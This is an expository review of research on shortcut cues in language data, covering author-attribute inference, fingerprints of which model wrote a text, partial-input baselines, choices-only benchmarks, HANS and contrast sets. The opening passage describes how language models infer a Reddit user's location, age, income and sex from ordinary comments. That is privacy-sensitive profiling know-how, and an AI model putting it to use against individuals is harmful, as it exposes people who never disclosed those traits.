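Language models can infer personal attributes of an author from ordinary text without knowing who the author is. Staab, Vero and colleagues drew attention to this with their study *Beyond Memorization* (2023). *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of their prompt that asks the model to act as an expert investigator, read one person's Reddit comments, reason about both the information and the language in them, and give its top three guesses for an attribute.

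A text can reveal its author's location, age, income and sex. Some clues are stated outright, while others require inference, as when someone mentions a landmark but not the city. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove explicit details such as names and cities do little against clues that require inference. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports inferring sensitive traits from Reddit comments with relatively simple models, so large models are not always necessary.

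How much a model infers depends partly on what evidence it is allowed to use. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the text doesn't support an inference. The model may use concrete clues such as a child's age or a school timeline, but may state a person's sex only if that person mentions it. These rules are sensible for profiling one individual, but a classifier trained on labelled texts has no such restrictions and will use any habit of language that is more common in one group than in another.

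In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 inferred an average of 86 distinct attributes per Reddit user. That figure doesn't show how many of the inferences were right.

*Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well application essays predict household income, using about 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Each applicant had written four essays of up to 350 words. The researchers measured content with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and obtained 70 topics. They measured style with 89 features from a standard word-counting program, such as the frequency of commas, pronouns and long words. They then used simple linear models to predict the household income that applicants had reported, and tested the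 predictions on applicants whose data had not been used to build the models.

| Predictor | Share of variance in income explained |
|---|---|
| Score on the SAT, a college entrance test | 12% |
| Essay style | 13% |
| Essay topics | 16% |
| Topics and style together | 17% |

Applicants' essays revealed more about their household income than their SAT scores did, although critics have called the SAT a "wealth test". For example, applicants from richer households wrote more about seeking answers to big questions, while those from poorer households wrote more about managing their time. The link is too weak to reliably infer any one applicant's household income. It may also depend partly on which four of the eight questions each applicant chose to answer, since the results were somewhat weaker for essays on a single question.

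The last row of the table shows that topics and style together explain 17% of the variance in income, not the roughly 29% they would explain if they carried separate information. Most of what style reveals about income is therefore also in the topics. Deleting the topical words from the essays would leave much of the information about income, because style alone still explains 13%. Comparing only applicants who wrote about the same mix of topics should remove more of it, since style adds just one percentage point once the topics are known.

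The essays were even more closely related to SAT scores, with topics explaining 49% of the variance and style 44%. Income does not account for all of this, since the relationship persisted among applicants with similar incomes. It was strongest in the middle of the income range, where topics explained about 40%.

### The fingerprints of language models

Many datasets now contain text from language models, and this text also carries traces of the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

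Length and formatting explain little of this accuracy. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts also scored between 88% and 99% on responses to other collections, so they had not just learned the subjects of the training prompts.

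Sun and colleagues then altered the text to find out which features identified its source. Shuffling the words of each response hardly lowered accuracy, which shows that word choice is enough without word order. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses, which changes the words. As with income in the essays, more than one feature of the text carries the information, so removing one feature does not remove it.

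That classifier had to choose among five models whose responses it had trained on. Desai and colleagues asked current models to name the source of a text without giving them training examples or a list of options. They collected about 2,500 stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models made by 11 companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for 35% of the others.

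The first figure makes Fable 5.2 look more accurate than it was, because the model also attributed many of the other companies' texts to these three. It was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". Some of these mistakes may reflect a real resemblance. Three of the models tested attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, and US agencies have reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company that made Kimi K3, trained it on Claude's output. In a separate comparison of word frequencies and punctuation, Kimi K3 was also closest to a Claude model.

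Telling AI text from human text is easier. On about 36,000 documents, the best models correctly identified who wrote the prose 94–95% of the time. Most of their errors were on human writing that an AI had edited or rewritten. Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified only one of 9,687 human documents as AI prose.

These fingerprints become a problem when a text's source correlates with its label. Suppose a researcher studying what makes arguments persuasive has one model write all the persuasive examples and another write all the unpersuasive ones. A classifier could then score 97% by recognising which model wrote each argument, without learning anything about persuasion.

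### From the author to the target

These cues therefore partly predict any target that correlates with who or what wrote the text. The prediction is more accurate when the text clearly reveals a trait of the author and that trait is strongly linked to the target.

A model could predict university grades from admission essays by estimating applicants' income, so its success alone would not show that the essays reveal motivation. Essay topics explained 16% of the variance in income, a correlation of about 0.4. If income had a correlation of 0.3 with grades, and nothing else linked the essays to grades, the predictions of a model that had learned only to estimate income would have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with grades. They would explain only about 1.4% of the variance in grades, but with 60,000 applicants the correlation would be highly statistically significant. A model that estimated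 SAT scores instead could do better. Topics have a correlation of about 0.7 with SAT scores, so if SAT scores had a correlation of 0.4 with grades, the predictions could reach a correlation of 0.28.

A model that recognises an author can predict fixed facts about that person much more accurately. Suppose half of the reviewers in a dataset work in industry, and the task is to predict which ones. A model that correctly identifies 55% of the reviewers, matches them to their employers and guesses at random for the rest would be right 55% + 22.5% = 77.5% of the time, even if people in industry reviewed papers no differently from anyone else.

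These calculations show that a cue is available, not that a particular model relies on it. For example, when judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, Opus 5.5 argued in 9.5% of its explanations for entirely human texts that a date in the text came from before language models were in use. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mention a year, changed every year to 2026, and asked again whether a human or an AI had written the prose and which had come up with the ideas. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on either question, about as many as when it judged the unchanged documents twice, so it hardly depended on the dates it cited. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about the ideas, 29 of them from human to AI, compared with 11 when it repeated the task on unchanged documents. Its accuracy on that question fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

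## Tests that withhold the intended signal

A partial-input baseline is a simple way to check whether a dataset contains a usable cue. Researchers delete the intended signal and measure how well a model can still predict the target. Pfungst's blinders did the opposite by hiding the cue from Hans and leaving him the question.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the procedure into four steps:

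1. Choose a part of the input to keep, one that should not be enough to give the answer.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

A prompted language model needs no training for this test, so researchers leave the rest of the input out of the prompt. Either way, they compare the result with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Without that comparison, a score can mislead. On one dataset described below, a partial-input model scored 85.3% only because it gave every item the same label, which was correct for 85.3% of them.

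When an essay or transcript doesn't divide neatly into parts, researchers can give the model only the suspected cue, such as the topic or the word count. The topic-only rule in the example with 1,000 texts was one such baseline, as was the check in which Opus 5.5 tried to name a reviewer from the title and abstract of the paper under review.

### Inference from the hypothesis alone

The best-known results come from natural language inference, in which the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Someone who sees only the hypothesis "a man is asleep" can't know the right label, because the label depends on the premise.

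For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many genres, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label.

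Much of this comes from the workers' habits. To write a true sentence, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or detail missing from the caption, with words such as "because", "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

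The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In the example workers saw, the premise described two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one said puppies were running to catch a stick, and the false one put the pets on a couch.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network given only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class rate on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. On SNLI the network scored 69.0%, which is 35 points above the majority-class rate. The best model of the time, given both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 89.3%, or 55 points above that rate.

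The gains on other datasets had different causes. For FN+, researchers made each hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise, and bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their model had labelled correctly. Of the 50 labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 labelled as not entailed. A model could therefore do fairly well by labelling ungrammatical hypotheses as not entailed.

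The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the majority class and 80.6% for the best published model that used the full input. But many SPR hypotheses were statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues don't think it is strictly wrong for a model to answer these from general knowledge, though such items provide little evidence of its ability to draw inferences. A high partial-input score can therefore come from knowledge of the world as well as from a quirk of the dataset.

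### The right ending without the story

Story Cloze tests common sense by having a model choose which of two endings fits a four-sentence story. To prevent shortcuts, its makers had the same person write both endings for a story, so that differences between authors couldn't give away the answer, and required each ending to be sensible when read by itself. They also tried nine baselines, all of which scored close to chance.

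In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier that picked the right ending to a story 72.4% of the time without access to the story. Guessing would give 50%, and the best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher than the classifier. The classifier used the length of the ending, sequences of four characters, and sequences of words in which part-of-speech tags replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Right endings were slightly longer than wrong ones (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns, while wrong endings had more negative words such as "hates". Four characters can capture part of a word like that, so the classifier may not have relied purely on style, but it couldn't have used how well an ending fitted the story.

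The endings differ because writing a sentence that doesn't fit a story is a different task from finishing the story properly. Having one person write both endings removes differences between writers, but the two tasks still differ. The same problem can arise in any dataset whose writers get different instructions for each label.

### Datasets written by language models

These datasets are about a decade old, and researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write such examples. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had each model write new hypotheses for about a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

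| Who wrote the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The language models' sentences were easier to classify than the workers'. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 93% for the original dataset, so a dataset can have mostly correct labels and still contain wording that predicts them.

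GPT-4's hypotheses also seem to follow the same patterns as the workers'. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on new human ones. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the prompt. "Couch" predicted contradiction in Mistral's sentences, and the example of a contradiction in the instructions has pets sitting on a couch. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more.

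### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, and one way to check them for shortcuts is to show the model the choices but hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this check with four open models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (how an everyday situation continues). The prompts included between 5 and 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model beat the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common answer label.

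Llama-2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four choices would give about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so Llama-2 may have reached this score by distinguishing human text from machine text.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these scores. To check for memorisation, they showed the models the question but made all four choices identical or left them blank. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the right answer could beat guessing, and the models did so only once, by a small margin.

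Another test checked whether some choices look right by themselves. The models saw one choice at a time and judged it true or false. If a model accepted the right answer along with one wrong one, it got half a point, since it would have had to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than with all four choices together, so they must have been comparing the choices. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one choice at a time.

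Finally, the models might have worked out what the question was. When the researchers told them to write the missing question and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as when they answered directly from the choices. The researchers examined 50 of Llama-2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of these, one of the choices answered the question that Llama-2 had written, and 18 of the 43 questions had the same meaning as the original.

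Unlike noticing that a sentence contains the word "nobody", inferring a hidden question from the answer choices takes some of the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for this kind of inference in newer models that can reason before they answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when given only the choices. But across 12 models and three benchmarks, reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 model-benchmark combinations, and longer reasoning added little.

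The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote out. The models recalled facts about the choices, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns and guessed at the question. Sometimes they used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Reconstructing the question was clearly associated with success, though these figures leave out successes in which the model never guessed at the question. Using shallow cues was associated with failure on ARC, but not clearly on MMLU.

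This evidence depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model chose its answer. In one check, Balepur and colleagues altered the choices in 42 questions, for instance by replacing a choice with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. This result makes the reasoning informative but doesn't prove that the models followed it, and the researchers treat it as "soft evidence".

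A model may also reconstruct a question because it saw the benchmark in training. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, but a model could remember the gist. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve current models can reconstruct about 25% of the questions in medical benchmarks from the answer choices. Models that reconstruct more questions also score higher on the ordinary test. Either greater medical knowledge or more exposure to the benchmarks would produce that pattern.

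### Separating shortcuts from inference

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the choices alone and guess the missing question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. A question counts as having a shortcut only if the models get the right answer by majority vote and the guessed question doesn't match.

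| Benchmark | Solved from the choices alone | Counted as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| MMLU | 49% | 12% |

The models also solved 55% of ARC from the choices alone, close to GPT-5's earlier score. On this evidence, choices-only accuracy greatly overstates how many questions have shortcuts. Removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of ten models on the ordinary test.

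The low figure for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, may be too low. Balepur and colleagues found that 47% of its questions appear online, so models may have remembered some of them instead of inferring them. An estimate as low as 6% is also rough because the best automatic judge agreed with human annotators about shortcuts 82% of the time, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the time. The rule can also overcount shortcuts. A model that knows three of the choices are false can find the fourth without guessing the question, which would count as a shortcut under the rule.

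Gemini 2.5 Pro used a real shortcut on an ARC question that asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the choices, the model picked the car engine because it was the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

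Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the answer choices. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes having the model write an answer, which another model compares with a reference answer. This changed the rankings of several models. In *From Small to Large*, removing the choices widened the average gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple choice had made the smaller models look closer to the larger ones than they were.

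*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the answer choices but pools them across several questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. A pool also contains more wrong answers to rule out, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. For benchmarks with enough questions about each passage, the researchers first remove every question that two of three models can answer without the passage.

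### A high score does not show reliance

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue is available. A model with the whole input may still ignore it.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right, which they called Easy, and those it got wrong, which they called Hard. They then tested three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The best one scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

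The gap fits that conclusion, but Hard items may also be more ambiguous or require harder inferences. A model that gave the same answers as the classifier would have scored 0% on the Hard items, because they are the ones the classifier got wrong. The score of 72.7% therefore suggests that the model made considerable use of the premise.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the full model's score doesn't measure reliance either. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, points out that this difference combines gains and losses:

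full accuracy − baseline accuracy = gains − losses

Gains are the items that only the full model gets right, and losses are those that only the baseline gets right. Suppose the full model scores 80% and the baseline 60%. The 20-point difference could come from gaining 20% of the items and losing none, as would happen if the full model followed the cue except where other evidence outweighed it. It could also come from gaining 35% and losing 15%, in which case the full model often departed from the cue even when the cue was right. Even zero losses wouldn't prove that the model relies on the cue, since a model that understood every item would also have none.

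In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models rely on the choices alone. They used a contrast set, in which pairs of questions have the same two choices but different right answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that uses only the choices will pick the same one both times, so it will get exactly one question right.

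All the questions in the set come from six existing commonsense datasets. A program linked two questions if the right answer to each meant nearly the same as a wrong answer to the other, which kept the wrong answers plausible. It then selected as many linked pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions.

The researchers gave 12 models both the question and the choices. A model that relied on the choices much more than the others did would have fallen in the ranking on the contrast set, but none did. The rankings on the original questions and the contrast set had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, where 1 means identical rankings. Only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

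This is good evidence that shortcuts in the choices did not determine which models ranked highest. It's weaker evidence about how much any one model relied on those shortcuts, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on them to a similar degree. The contrast set also has two choices per question, while the original questions have up to eight.

Another control pairs each question with the answer choices from a different question, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) does. A model that depends on the question should then fall to chance, while one that depends on the choices should still tend to pick the option that was originally correct. However, a score above chance wouldn't show that the model depends on the choices in the normal test, since it might use them only when they don't fit the question.

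### A low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input model can fail because it is too weak to find the cue. The nine baselines that Story Cloze's creators tried scored near chance, but Schwartz and colleagues later reached 72.4% from the endings alone. In the paper on medical questions, a baseline that picks whichever option was most often correct in training scores only 28%. This baseline can't compare the choices or guess the missing question, as a large language model can, so its low score is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

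Even a perfect partial-input model will miss a cue that lies in the combination of two parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI. They put A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis, so that the two words together gave the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
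| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither the premise's code word nor the hypothesis's gives any information about the label on its own. A model given both code words can get every item right by learning the label for each of the nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

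The researchers then looked for a natural cue of this kind in the original SNLI. BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. One newly solved item paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In the training data, captions that end in "camera" often describe someone smiling, which contradicts crying.

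Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader, so they count the improvement as a shortcut. That may be too strict, since people tend to smile at cameras and a reader could make the same guess. But the example shows how a model could appear to use the premise while relying on a single word.

A dataset can still contain shortcuts after its makers have removed every item that a baseline can solve. The makers of SWAG, a test of how situations continue, chose wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues warn that BERT could have found cues that the simple classifiers missed, though it may also have understood more than they did.

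Removing items can also create new cues. If someone deletes every SNLI contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" will be neutral or entailed, and the word will become a cue against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead of deleting the easy items, which also contain useful knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. Another option is to keep the data and use a partial-input model during training to steer the main model away from the cue, as product-of-experts training does.

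## Tests that edit the text

A partial-input baseline can show that a cue is available. To test whether a model relies on it, researchers give the model complete texts in which the cue and the intended signal point to different answers. They either build a challenge set, a collection of items for which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or make counterfactual edits, which change one property of a text and keep the rest as constant as possible.

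Suppose we suspect that a model calls a hypothesis entailed whenever all of its words appear in the premise. The model correctly answers that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it could have done so by matching words. A challenge set would pair the same hypothesis with "The actor was paid by the judge". All the words still match, so a model that relies on this shortcut would wrongly answer "entailed".

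Changing one premise into the other is also a counterfactual edit. It swaps the actor and the judge, which reverses the meaning without changing the word overlap, so the model's answer should change. Other edits change the cue but keep the meaning. If we reword the hypothesis as "The actor gave the judge money", fewer words match, but the original premise still entails it, so the answer should stay the same. A model that always passes this second kind of test is counterfactually invariant to the cue.

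### Word overlap in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to test three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis:

- Overlap: every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This rule fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which doesn't entail "The actor danced".
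- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This rule fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The artist slept".

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 items each, and the rule gives the right answer for half of the templates. The researchers tested BERT and three other models, all trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly always right when the rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong, though guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but 0% on the HANS items that simply swap subject and object.

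Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. Crowd workers also did worse on HANS than on MultiNLI (76% against 92%), but they were about equally accurate on the entailed items (75%) and the others (77%). The training data is a more likely cause, because only about a tenth of the MultiNLI training pairs with this overlap contradict the rule. Of those 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could get those 133 right with a second shortcut based on negation.

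When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But BERT sometimes failed on sentence types left out of the added items, and seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because the added items included only passives that don't.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested later models on HANS items without examples or further training. The table shows, for each rule, the models' accuracy on the items where that rule gives the wrong answer.

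| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini Pro | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| Llama-2 13B | 42% | 6% | 1% |

GPT-4 averaged about 85%, above the crowd workers' 77%. Llama-2 13B shows the old pattern, since it scored at least 96% wherever the rules were right. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

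Adding solved examples to the prompt can lower a model's accuracy on items that contradict the overlap rule. With three examples from MultiNLI, Llama-2 70B fell from 41% to 4% on these items, while its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at about 58%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61%.

### Cue words in an argument task

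Another early test used a dataset in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded from its first experiments that looking at words or phrases would not be enough to solve the task.

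BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT could reach 71% from the warrants alone. The strongest single cue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. In the test set, the warrant with "not" was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other words too.

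Niven and Kao balanced all such cues by adding a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the warrants gets exactly half of the items right. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on the balanced set, and its best run scored 53%.

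A score near 50% suggests that BERT often chose the wrong warrant in a mirrored item for the same reason it chose the right one in the original. Harder wording in the mirrored items could not easily produce a score this low, because BERT would have scored about 63% overall if it had kept its 77% on the originals and guessed on the mirrored items.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion applies to models trained on this dataset's 1,210 examples, and a drop like this can't show what BERT would learn from better data. Adding mirrored items to the training data raised accuracy above chance, but the researchers attribute the gain to other statistical patterns that link claims with warrants.

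*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) still includes the original dataset among its 46 argument tasks for models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. The dataset's cue words are less of a risk for models prompted without examples than they were for BERT.

### Small edits that reverse the answer

HANS and the mirrored arguments each target a particular kind of cue, whereas a contrast set is designed around the task. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test items, usually changing the right answer but leaving most of the incidental wording in place. For example, the answer to a question about the order of two events changes when "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" becomes "before she was picked". In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such edits for ten datasets and tested a leading model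 of the time on each. Five of the results are below. Scores are accuracy, except for DROP (F1) and MC-TACO (exact matches).

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
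| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The last column gives the share of sets in which the model got the original and all its edited versions right. Every edit to the film reviews reversed the label, so a model that ignored the edits would have scored 0% there. BERT scored 77.8%, so its answer changed with the edit in at least that share of pairs, and it can't have relied heavily on anything the editors left unchanged.

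People did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%). On Quoref, a test of what pronouns and names refer to, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's loss may be because the edited examples are harder. Gardner and colleagues warn that only failure on a contrast set is informative, because a model that passes could still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

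Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make similar edits on a larger scale. The workers had to reverse the sentiment of a film review while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and "3 stars" to "8 stars". A model based on word counts, trained on 1,707 original reviews, scored 80% on new original reviews but 51% on edited ones. An LSTM fell from 79% to 56%, while BERT fell only from 87% to 82%.

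The simple model had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors had no reason to change such words, so the words appeared with both labels in the combined set of original and edited reviews. When trained on this set, the model scored 84% on original reviews and 87% on edited ones.

BERT's accuracy fell from 72% to 40% when the workers edited premises in SNLI. That model was trained on about 1,700 examples, but one trained on 500,000 still fell from 90% to 54%. A model trained on the hypotheses alone fell from 69% to 15%, well below chance. Its input doesn't include the premise, so its answer stays the same when an edit changes the correct one, and any answer that was right becomes wrong. BERT's higher scores show that it made some use of the premise.

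### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Grammar can also be a cue. If most training questions about geography share one sentence pattern and most questions about films share another, a model may use the pattern to decide what kind of answer to give. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this link between pattern and subject a correlation between syntax and domain. They describe the patterns as grammatical templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adjective, noun, verb.

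To separate a template from its meaning, they wrote five versions of each prompt. Synonyms keep both the template and the meaning. Antonyms and nonsense keep only the template, and a paraphrase keeps only the meaning. Their synthetic training set consisted of linked pairs, such as Paris and France, with different templates for each subject area. After fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on it, they tested the pairs with templates from the right area and from other areas. These are the accuracies for the base model with 13 billion parameters:

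| Version | Example of wording | Same area | Other area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 37% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 92% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 92% | 43% |
| Nonsense | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 7% | 9% |
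| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 81% | 55% |

For the exact, synonym and antonym versions, accuracy fell by an average of 51 points across base models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The high score with antonyms suggests that the model's answers depended little on what the words meant. But a template alone was not enough, because the nonsense version did not work. The antonym version also keeps small words such as "is" and "a", which may have helped the model recognise it.

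The size of the loss is hard to interpret because many prompts don't specify which fact the model should give. One prompt was "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and the expected answer was "Spain". But the template came from questions about what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province", which is a reasonable continuation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a sentence pattern as a sign of the subject, but it doesn't clearly show the pattern overriding a stated meaning.

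Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same reliance in models they had not trained on the synthetic set. They used instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection, for two tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets and natural language inference. Each cell shows accuracy with templates from the same area, then with templates from other areas.

| Model | Tweets, synonyms | Tweets, antonyms | Inference, synonyms | Inference, antonyms |
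|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% → 48% | 46% → 33% | 61% → 46% | 35% → 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 67% → 22% | 84% → 81% | 53% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 50% → 14% | 44% → 21% | 89% → 72% |

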